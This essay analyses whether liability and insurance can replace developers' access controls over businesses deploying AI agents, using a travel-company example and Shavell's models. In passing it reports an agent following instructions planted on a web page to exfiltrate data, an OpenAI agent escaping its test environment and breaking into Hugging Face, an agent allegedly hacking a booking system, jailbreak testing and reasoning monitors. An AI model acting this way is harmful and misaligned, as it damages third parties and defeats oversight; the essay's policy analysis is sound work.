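# Liability and Insurance as Alternatives to Developer Controls over Third-Party AI Agents

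## Who builds, runs and uses an AI agent, and how its harms can be governed

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or running code, with little human review of each step. Most businesses that use agents do not train the underlying AI model. They rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or download one that a developer has released, and then add their own instructions, data and software tools. So when an agent leaks private records or pays the wrong person, at least two companies have usually contributed to the harm, including the model's developer and the business that set up the agent.

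The law can make businesses pay for the harm their agents cause, and require them to insure against it, in the hope that they will take care to prevent it. Alternatively, developers can restrict in advance who may build what on their models. These restrictions bind every business, including the many that would never have hurt anyone, and they rely on the judgment of a company that sees little of what its customers do. Liability leaves businesses free to build, but it applies only after someone has been harmed, and it achieves little against a business with no money. Whether liability and insurance can replace developers' restrictions depends a good deal on what each party knows and can change between the training of a model and the harm.

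An agent has more freedom than older software in how it achieves a goal. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The agent decides how to achieve the user's goal, changes its plan as information comes in, and calls on other programs or agents for help, so nobody can list beforehand everything it will do.

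### One agent, four parties

A travel company that arranges business trips for employers might rent a model and use it to build an agent that can read customer records, change bookings and make payments. If an office manager at a client firm asks the agent to move Thursday's group to a later flight, the agent looks up the travellers, searches for seats, pays the fare difference and writes to the hotel without further instructions.

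The developer is the company that trained the model and rents it out. The deployer is the travel company, which built the agent and put it into service. The user is the office manager, who gave the agent its task. The travellers, whose passport numbers and card details are in the records, are third parties. The agent can harm them, though they have no contract with the developer or the deployer.

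A developer that hosts a model can observe only part of what an agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a computer-security study of how to trace a harmful agent to its owner, explains that the developer can record the input, output, time and customer account for each call to the model. It does not see the agent's tools, the machines the agent runs on, or what the agent does in the outside world. The travel company's developer could, if it looked, read the model's request to export records, but it could not see whether the export went through. It could also retrain the model, block kinds of request and suspend the account. But if the travel company had downloaded a released model and run it on its own machines, the calls would never reach the developer, so it would have no log to read and no account to suspend.

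The deployer controls most of what matters for a particular agent. It writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, and decides whether the agent can open the whole customer database or only one booking at a time. But it depends on the developer for knowledge of the model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress that developers also depend on deployers, because a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has connected its model to certain tools in a certain setting. They also note that some faults, such as a tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every agent. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as Reed and colleagues observe, although they are the ones who adapt the model to the setting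 where harm happens.

The office manager knows best what the task is for and can word it carefully, but may not know about weaknesses that the developer or the travel company has already found. The travellers know least. In one example from Chocron and colleagues, a browsing agent encounters an instruction planted on a web page and begins to send data out. The owner of the affected system sees the loss, or some odd requests, but nothing that identifies the business behind them. Even an expert victim can have trouble identifying the source. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the two firms established its origin only when their separate investigations converged. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar gap in how builders document and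 equip their agents. Effects on third parties were plainly visible in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but these artefacts rarely gave the affected person notice of an act, an identifier for it or a way to challenge it.

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party has complete information, and that putting the whole burden on one of them makes it answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a strong objection to a rule about blame but a weaker one to a rule about who pays, because a company can budget for a risk and insure it without understanding what causes it, provided that someone knows roughly how often the harm occurs and how much it costs.

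The EU AI Act uses some of the same words differently. Its "deployer" is the party Reed and colleagues call the user, and its "provider" is whoever develops an AI system. A travel company that builds its own agent on a rented model and runs it would probably be both.

### Control, liability and insurance

Developer controls are limits a developer places on deployers through usage rules, identity checks, tiered access, monitoring and suspension. They operate before any harm occurs and rest on a private contract between the two companies. The travellers are not parties to that contract and have no say in how strictly the developer enforces it.

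Liability applies after a harm, when a court orders someone to pay. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) calls liability the stick and says it has two purposes, to compensate the victim and to deter future injuries. Deterrence is the purpose that competes with developer controls, and it works only if companies expect to be held liable. The travel company will spend money on precautions today if it believes that, after a leak, someone would trace the harm to it, win in court and collect.

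An insurer charges a deployer a fixed premium now and promises to cover a loss if one occurs later. If the premium is lower for deployers that take precautions, they have an immediate financial reason to be careful, even when any leak would be years away.

Courts have several rules for deciding who pays, and they give deployers different reasons to be careful.

Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. In English law, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm (Whittaker, 2026, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

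Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it took care. The victim must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but the court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

Under product liability, the makers and sellers of a defective product must pay for the injury or property damage that the defect causes. It began as a form of strict liability, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift towards negligence for design and warning defects, where the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate.

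Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong even if the first party is not at fault, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Whittaker explains that under English law the travel company could be vicariously liable for a clerk who misused the agent, but not for the agent itself, because an AI system is not a legal person.

The travellers do not need a contract to bring a claim. According to an article in Lawfare, a company owes a general duty of care, regardless of contract, to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Within the chain, a developer and a deployer can agree by contract which of them ultimately bears a loss.

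Li, an actuary writing for other actuaries, says in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the basic principle is settled: agents are tools, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. But the owner does not always have to pay. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a tool or a human agent that fails is not absolute, and depends on what the owner could foresee and which precautions it took. If a travel company took every reasonable precaution and a leak still occurred, it would owe the travellers nothing under negligence but full compensation under strict liability.

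The premium is the price of an insurance policy, which the customer usually pays each year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a policy has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $5 million. On a $2 million claim, the customer pays $100,000 and the insurer pays $1.9 million. On a $10 million claim, the insurer pays $5 million and the customer pays the other $5 million.

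Moral hazard is the drop in care that can follow when someone else bears the loss. For example, a fully insured travel company has less reason to pay staff to watch its AI agent. A deductible is one remedy, because the company still bears part of the loss. Adverse selection happens earlier, when the insurer sells the policy. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes it as people with an above-average chance of loss seeking more cover. An insurer that cannot tell careful deployers from careless ones has to charge them the same price. Some careful deployers then find that price too high and leave, which raises the average risk among those who stay.

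### Whose loss it is

AI agents have already caused financial loss or inconvenience to several kinds of people. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost the business more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Haykel describes a case in which a reporter using OpenAI's agent Operator lost $31.43 when it bought eggs without permission. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that an Australian asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone who had never dealt with it.

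A deployer bears its own losses even without liability law. If the travel company's agent pays for the wrong flights, the company loses money and so has a strong reason to fix the agent. Harm to the travellers costs the company money only if customers leave or a court orders it to pay, so only this second kind of loss needs liability law. Insurers sell cover for both. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, explains in its advice on cyber insurance that third-party cover applies when other people bring claims against the company, and includes settlements, damages and litigation costs. First-party cover is for the company's own losses, such as the cost of forensic work to investigate a breach.

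Published figures on data breaches either count mainly the breached company's own losses or combine them with losses to other people. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average at a record $4.99 million and attributes the rise to detection, escalation and lost business, all of which the breached company bears. The US average is about $11.5 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). These figures indicate the scale of losses from breaches, but they do not measure the losses of the people whose details were leaked.

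### The travel company in numbers

The travel company has $1 million in assets. A leak of its records would cause third parties $10 million in losses from fraud and from the time and fees needed to replace cards and passports. A court could order the company to pay all of it, but the travellers could collect no more than $1 million, leaving them with $9 million in losses. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it has too few assets to pay the damages. An insurance policy with a $5 million limit would reduce the travellers' shortfall to $4 million.

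We are assuming both the $10 million figure and that a court would award all of it. The second assumption is generous to the travellers. Ramakrishnan, writing mainly about developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that American negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and much of the harm from leaked records is purely financial.

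Requiring an employee to approve each export of records would make a leak less likely. A planted instruction might still push the agent into requesting an export, but the file would not be sent unless the employee approved it. The check adds wage costs and slows the service. Reed and colleagues also warn that people who review an AI system's suggestions may start to rubber-stamp them, and some leaks would bypass the check. In one of Li's hypothetical cases, an agent gives away its own login credentials while calling an outside service. A thief could use them to copy the records without going through the agent.

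It is hard to tell from the breach data how much such precautions help in practice. Claims Journal reports that 92 percent of the companies in IBM's study that had suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. But all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so it has no unharmed firms to compare them with. The travel company can at least install the approval step in its own software whenever it chooses to pay for it. The developer could require the same step in its terms of service, but it could not confirm from its side of the connection that anyone was looking at the exports.

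## What developers' access controls can and cannot prevent

Developers already require human approval in their contracts, though mostly for businesses unlike the travel company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes deployers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. If an agent advises an individual or makes a decision about one in a field such as medicine, credit, hiring or housing, a qualified person must review the output first, and the deployer must disclose that it used AI. This rule doesn't cover booking flights or paying fare differences, so the travel company could run its agent without human review and still comply with it.

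OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Until October 2022, OpenAI also made businesses wait for approval after they submitted an application built on its models. It then dropped the wait, and about two weeks later it stopped requiring businesses to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. It still requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for businesses that build a model into their own product. Most agents can therefore go live without anyone at OpenAI having looked at their design.

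Developers enforce these rules mainly by cutting off access. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its traffic, or suspend or close its account. Under a version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, OpenAI can also suspend a customer to prevent a credible risk of harm to a third party, without waiting for a leak or for a court to decide who was at fault.

### Restricting a capability: Mythos and Fable

Developers are much stricter about a few dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic limited access to 11 partners, including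 Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In June it admitted about 150 more, which first had to meet its security requirements.

A week after that expansion, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which remained restricted, but it has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and Anthropic informs the user. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Soon after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models, so deployers temporarily lost access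 regardless of what they were building.

By October, Anthropic was vetting security users through a formal programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
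| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Applicants prove who they are with a government photo ID and, if they represent an organisation, its registration details. Organisations must also attest to security measures such as multi-factor authentication. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A business that wants to sell a security agent needs separate approval for each product, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic therefore decides who may build what, but only in this narrow field.

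OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its model Astra. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a monitor also checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but an agent that a deployer runs through OpenAI's API stops.

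### When a gatekeeper works

Lawyers call a party in the developer's position a gatekeeper, because it can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Auditors are a familiar example. A company that needs audited accounts to sell shares cannot go through with a fraudulent sale if every auditor refuses to sign. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such parties liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from. His answer has four conditions:

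- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper's own interests do not already give it enough reason to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Gatekeeping fails if wrongdoers can find a laxer gatekeeper or bribe one, or if checks on honest customers cost more than the harm they prevent. Kraakman's analysis of gatekeeping concerned legal duties, whereas developers mostly police deployers through contracts the developers write themselves. But preventing misconduct reliably and detecting it affordably matter just as much when the policing is voluntary.

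#### Misusers whom damages do not deter

Damages awards would do little to deter a criminal gang that uses an agent to break into hospitals, because its members may be anonymous, abroad or without assets that a court can reach. A developer can refuse the gang's requests without having to find or sue anyone. This is the best argument for developer controls, since liability is not a good substitute for them in such cases.

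The safeguards do not stop everyone, however. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking Fable 5's protections, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they can operate at scale. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse.

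The travel company has a name, an address and customers, and it does not want its records to leak. The threat of damages also gives it a reason to take care, at least up to the $1 million it owns. Kraakman's first condition holds for the gang but only partly for the travel company, whose incentive is too weak mainly because it cannot pay for the whole loss.

Access controls also don't cover a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agent responsible was running in one of OpenAI's own tests.

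#### Whether developers want to police their customers

Developers have some reason to take precautions even without a legal duty. Anthropic held back a model it could have sold widely, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Presumably neither company wants to be associated with a major cyberattack.

But the customers who need the closest vetting can also be valuable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Developers' conflict of interest is a reason for suspicion, but neither report shows a developer lowering its standards for money.

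Developers probably have much less incentive to act against a careless booking agent than against a hacking tool. If OpenAI suspends the travel company, it loses a paying customer. If it does nothing and the records leak, its business terms require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party lawsuits over the customer's application. OpenAI would still bear some risk if a court held it liable, because the travel company might not have the money to pay.

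A legal duty to police deployers could correct this. *The New Gatekeepers*, by Van Loo, describes precedents in other industries, where firms must reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo thinks this is a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed version would create a large area of unaccountable authority. Developers' contracts already give them wide discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI lets customers appeal against enforcement decisions, but hears the appeals itself.

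#### What detection costs, and who bears the cost

The same request can be harmless or criminal depending on who makes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person asking may be the owner, who wants to fix the flaws, or a thief who has copied the code. A developer that cannot tell them apart has to block some honest customers or help some criminals.

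Anthropic chose to block more, and it acknowledges that some of the blocked requests are harmless. Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If a deployer's agent ran 10,000 sessions a day at that average, a weaker model might take over in as many as 500 of them. The burden is uneven because at launch Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests. A drug company might therefore find the model unusable for its main work, while a travel company would hardly notice. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its limits on Astra will prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues more generally that restrictions become blunter the further up the supply chain they apply.

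Vetting reduces the burden of access controls on legitimate users. A security firm, for example, can prove its identity and get the fuller capability. An answer from a weaker model is also usually better than a refusal. But vetting takes staff, and Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already running late because of high demand.

Accidents are harder to detect than forbidden topics. A request to export customer records looks like normal business for a booking agent, and the developer often does not know which exports the travel company permits. A monitor like Astra's might detect that the agent has started following instructions from a web page instead of its user. Detection would be more likely if the travel company had written its limits into the agent's standing instructions, because the monitor could then compare them with the agent's actions.

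Developers could demand more information. Anthropic already asks businesses selling a security service how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It could ask every travel company and dental practice similar questions, but someone would have to read the answers and check that they remained true after each software update. OpenAI's abandoned approval process suggests that this is hard to sustain for ordinary applications, although the company's published record of changes does not include a reason why it dropped the process.

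Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. It could also discourage them from monitoring deployers. If a developer is liable only for misuse it knew about, it may limit its liability by looking less closely. A duty to monitor would therefore have to penalise developers for failing to look for misuse as well as for failing to act on it.

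A developer does see activity across many deployers. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a hotel's website and 40 companies' booking agents read it. Each company sees one strange request, but their shared developer could see all 40, block the instruction and warn the companies that have not yet lost anything. No single deployer could do this from its own records, and a lawsuit would come too late to prevent the losses. The developer would still miss some cases, since some customers have exemptions from Anthropic's data retention rules and some companies use other developers' models. Even so, the developer is much better placed than anyone else to warn of this kind of attack.

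### What changes when anyone can download the model

All of this applies only when the deployer has to go through the developer for each answer. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that releases its weights can attach a licence forbidding certain uses and can stop offering the file, but it cannot recall existing copies, monitor how people use them or suspend anyone. People can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

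This weakens controls most where they would otherwise be most useful. A criminal who cannot pass Anthropic's identity check can switch to a downloadable model if one is good enough, while an honest security firm stays and completes the check. Kraakman's requirement that the wrongdoer have no alternative is therefore met only while the restricted models are well ahead of the freely available ones. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

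A delay of that length can still be valuable, because later models cannot exploit flaws that people have already repaired. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The benefit depends on how quickly people repair them, and Anthropic reports that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

The travel company gains less from the delay. Its agent can leak passport numbers without exceptional hacking ability. It needs only access to the records and a way to send them out, and the company can give both to an ordinary downloaded model. Keeping the most capable models from criminals may protect the company from some attacks, but it does not remove excess permissions from the company's own agent.

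## When liability can replace control in advance

The travel company could remove those permissions itself. If the risk of having to pay for a leak were enough to make it do so, the developer would not need to restrict the company's booking agent, and extra rules would mostly be a burden.

The Harvard economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, worked out when to expect this. He compared liability with safety regulation, in which a public authority tells people how careful to be before anything goes wrong. The choice between them depends on four questions:

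- Who knows more about the risk, the authority or the person creating it?
- Can that person pay for all the harm they might do?
- Might they escape a lawsuit?
- What does each system cost to run?

Liability works well for everyday accidents. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage. The tree's owner knows more about it than any official does and can probably afford to repair a garage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Regulation suits a dam whose collapse would cost far more than its owner has, or a pollutant whose victims cannot tell what made them ill. The booking agent shares features with all three cases. The travel company knows its own software and permissions, as the owner knows the tree, but a leak could cost ten times what the company has, and the travellers may never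 learn where their details came from.

The fourth question, whether liability or inspection costs less to run, has a less obvious answer. Liability costs nothing to run until someone suffers harm, whereas inspectors have to check careful and careless deployers alike. But *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that each dollar a victim receives costs a dollar or more in legal fees, time and other expenses. At a dollar per dollar, a deployer with a 1 percent yearly chance of paying $10 million would generate expected legal costs of $100,000 a year. Inspections that made the lawsuits unnecessary could cost almost that much and still be cheaper. If the same deployer could cause only $20,000 of harm, the expected legal costs would be $200 a year, and hardly any inspection would cost less. The ratio is an average and may well be lower for very large claims, but liability's cost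 advantage is clearest for agents that can do only modest damage.

### A developer in the regulator's place

Shavell's regulator lacks information, but it chooses rules to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions. A developer puts its own business interests first. Suppose that requiring human approval of exports would prevent $300,000 of expected harm a year at a typical deployer and cost that deployer $150,000. Shavell's regulator would require approval. A developer that expected to bear a twentieth of the harm would value the benefit at only $15,000, and could easily lose more than that if the customer left for a competitor. A developer that fears a scandal may instead block too much, because the honest business it turns away bears most of the loss from a refusal.

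A regulated firm must meet the standard or give up the activity, whereas a deployer can switch to another model.

Shavell's regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones, so it has to set one standard for all. Safer firms then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. A developer has somewhat better information, since it can see suspicious traffic from a single account and tighten its rules for that account. But it knows too little about each agent to tailor its rules to the risk of accidents. If it required human approval for every booking agent, the rule would burden agents that only look up flight times as well as those that can export passport numbers.

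The developer may know more than its customers about the AI model itself. In an extension of Shavell's model that covers this case, each firm knows its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows about a further danger common to all of them. If firms underestimate that danger, the threat of liability leaves them less careful than they should be, and a required minimum level of care can make up the difference. In a numerical example, the best minimum spending on care is zero when the hidden danger adds nothing to the harm from an accident, $70 when it adds $10,000, and $81 when it adds $20,000.

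The model assumes that the regulator does not tell firms what it knows, but a developer could tell deployers how often its AI model follows instructions planted on web pages. Deployers could then choose their own precautions, and the case for imposing minimum precautions would be weaker.

### What the travel company would spend on care

Let x be the amount the travel company spends on care each year, and p(x) the chance of a leak at that level of spending. Let h be the harm from a leak, w the company's assets, and q the chance that the company has to pay after a leak. In Shavell's model, a company under strict liability chooses x to minimise

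x + q · p(x) · min(h, w)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because the company cannot pay more than it has. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) · h, which counts all the harm. The company takes too little care if q is less than 1 or its assets are less than the harm.

Suppose that having an employee approve each export costs $150,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million leak from 4 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $400,000 to $100,000, so the precaution saves society twice what it costs. The travel company has only $1 million. Even if it has to pay after every leak, its expected payments fall only from $40,000 to $10,000, and it will not spend $150,000 to save $30,000. A rich company that has to pay after only 40 percent of leaks would save $120,000, so it would not buy the precaution either.

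The result can change under a negligence rule. If courts treat the approval step as reasonable care, a company that adopts it avoids all of its expected liability, including liability for leaks that the step doesn't prevent.

| Deployer | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, always has to pay | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Rich, has to pay after 40% of leaks | $120,000 | $160,000 |
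| $1 million in assets, always has to pay up to that amount | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Under negligence, the rich company that often escapes payment buys the check, but only by a narrow margin. It would not buy the check if courts wrongly found careful companies negligent in more than a quarter of the cases they decided. The travel company doesn't buy the check under either rule. For the check to be worth buying, it would need more than $3.75 million in assets under negligence, or more than $5 million under strict liability.

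In a related argument, Ramakrishnan says that a developer worth less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether its model does one trillion dollars of damage or five, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster. A negligence rule gives it some reason to, because extra precautions might persuade a jury that it was careful.

The travel company still has some incentive to invest in safety despite its thin assets. Because it bears a tenth of the harm, under strict liability it will pay for any precaution that saves society more than ten dollars for each dollar spent. Limiting the agent to one booking at a time might qualify, if it takes an engineer only a few days. For the rich company that pays 40 percent of the time, a precaution needs to save society only more than $2.50 for each dollar spent.

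The formula also leaves out the company's own losses from a leak, which could be enough to persuade the rich company to buy the check. Under strict liability, the check costs that company $30,000 a year more than it saves, and own losses of $1 million per leak would make it break even. The average breach cost reported by IBM is several times that, so many rich companies would probably buy the check even if victims seldom sued. Own losses add less to the travel company's incentive, because it can lose only $1 million in total, including anything it pays victims.

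Shavell's basic numerical example illustrates how weak liability must be before a direct rule does better. Each firm in it could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator that cannot tell the firms apart does best by requiring each to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this rule if the firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65 percent. At $60,000 and 50 percent, the rule does better.

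Combining liability with the rule works even better in the first two cases. The regulator can lower its minimum to $70 or $76 because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. In the third case, liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule. The exact crossing point depends on invented numbers, but every firm in the example bears a larger share of the harm it causes than the travel company does. In the basic model, liability makes the rule unnecessary only when firms can always pay for the harm in full and are always made to do so.

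That condition is hard to meet, but the rule need not come from a developer. A public regulator could impose it. Shavell lists other remedies for parties with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, including minimum asset requirements and making a second party liable if it has some control over the first. Compulsory insurance is another possibility.

### Deployers that escape payment

A deployer has to pay only if the victims notice the harm, trace it to the deployer, sue and win. If travellers notice a leak 80 percent of the time, trace it in 70 percent of those cases, and win payment in 70 percent of the cases they trace, the company pays after about 39 percent of leaks.

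A traveller who finds an unfamiliar charge on a card may have given its number to dozens of companies, and so may not know which one to sue. Each traveller's loss may also be small. If 20,000 travellers share a $10 million loss equally, each loses $500, which is too little to justify a lawsuit unless they can sue together. Shavell points out that when suing costs more than the harm, no victim sues and so no injurer takes care, even if spending a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it. Curl and Rozenshtein add that relying heavily on liability may leave people who cannot afford lawyers systematically undercompensated.

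Economists usually propose raising damages to make up for the cases in which a company doesn't pay. If a company pays after 40 percent of leaks, a court could award two and a half times the harm, or $25 million for a $10 million leak. That would restore the incentive to prevent leaks for a company with at least $25 million, but not for the travel company, which cannot pay even the original $10 million.

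For harms too large for anyone to collect full damages, Weil (2024) proposes in *The limits of liability* that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in "near miss" cases, where the same kind of risk caused a smaller harm that the defendant could pay for. Suppose small leaks of a few records are five times as common as the $10 million leak, and the approval step cuts both by three-quarters. If each small leak cost the travel company its whole $1 million, the step would save it $150,000 a year on small leaks and $30,000 on large ones, enough to make the step worth buying. But courts would have to bankrupt companies over leaks that did little damage, and Weil accepts that the method fails for dangers that come without warning.

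Liability cannot deter an operator that nobody can find. If q is zero, the formula reduces to x, so the operator's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care, regardless of its wealth or the size of the damages. An operator abroad may be nearly as safe, because victims can struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with few assets in their own country. Weil, who supports a central role for liability in governing AI, suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

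Operators of downloaded models are harder to trace because the developer has no logs of their use. Ramakrishnan, writing about suits against developers, also notes that victims of a cyberattack that used such a model will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

Identity checks by developers therefore help liability to work. If better records raised the rich company's chance of paying from 40 to 60 percent, the approval step would save the company $180,000 a year under strict liability, so it would add the step without the developer requiring it. The check puts little burden on honest deployers and doesn't restrict what they build. It helps only if the developer keeps the records and gives them to a court on request. It doesn't work against stolen identities or downloaded models, or when a shell company passes the check honestly but has no money.

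For people courts cannot reach, Curl and Rozenshtein see more promise in controlling concentrated infrastructure such as advanced chips and cloud computing. That may work for operators who need a lot of computing power, but a booking agent running on a small downloaded model needs much less.

### A bank, a start-up and an anonymous operator

A large bank that runs a payments agent is a good candidate for liability. It knows its systems and customers far better than the developer does, and it can pay for most mistakes. A customer whose money has gone to the wrong account can usually see this on a statement and knows whom to blame. Rules from the developer about how the bank should approve payments would add little, though the developer should still warn the bank about weaknesses in the model. The bank looks less suitable if the harm is a data leak that surfaces months later with nothing to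 connect it to the bank, because the bank is then much less likely to have to pay, even though its assets are the same.

Suppose a start-up with $200,000 in assets runs the same booking agent as the travel company. It too may understand its product better than anyone else, and its customers know its name, so it passes two of the tests. But under strict liability, the approval step would save it only $6,000 a year. Its limited assets also affect whether it would run the agent at all. Without the approval step, the agent causes other people $400,000 a year in expected harm, but the start-up's own expected payments are only $8,000. If the agent earned $50,000 a year after other costs, the start-up would profit from running it even though the expected harm to others was far greater than those earnings.

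A large claim could make the start-up even more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a judgment it cannot pay may take on risky projects in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it loses nothing more if they fail. A failing start-up has the same incentive. Some control in advance therefore makes sense for such a start-up, whether from a developer, a regulator or an insurer, but only if its agent can do serious harm. A start-up whose agent could never cause more than $50,000 of damage can pay for it in full.

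An anonymous operator fails the third test completely, so its knowledge and assets hardly matter. A developer that requires customers to identify themselves can exclude some of these operators and make others possible to sue. Neither the developer nor the courts can do much about an anonymous operator running a downloaded model until someone identifies the operator. Until then, potential victims have to protect themselves, for instance by limiting what an unknown agent can do on their systems.

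Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast for anyone to respond. This matters less for the bank, because the threat of liability gives it a reason to prevent even a permanent loss. For the start-up and the anonymous operator it matters a great deal, because if the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them, suing them afterwards cannot retrieve leaked passport numbers.

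### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for risks

The formula assumes that a company knows how likely a leak is and how much its precautions help. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from finding out, because testing a model creates a record. If the model later hurts someone, lawyers can use that record to argue that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. The record could also help show that the developer took reasonable care, but a self-interested company may decide that the safest course is not to test.

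Other industries have this problem too, but their regulators often require tests and disclosure. Ramakrishnan considers it especially serious in AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well. Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase the award, and evidence that the model caused the harm would hurt the developer more. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

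Deployers face some of the same temptation. Suppose the rich company has no approval step and could halve its chance of paying, from 40 to 20 percent, by keeping no logs of its agent's actions. That would save it $80,000 a year at almost no cost. The approval step would save it $120,000 under strict liability but costs $150,000, so the company would do better financially by concealing what its agent did. A company might even run a downloaded model on its own machines so that no developer has a log.

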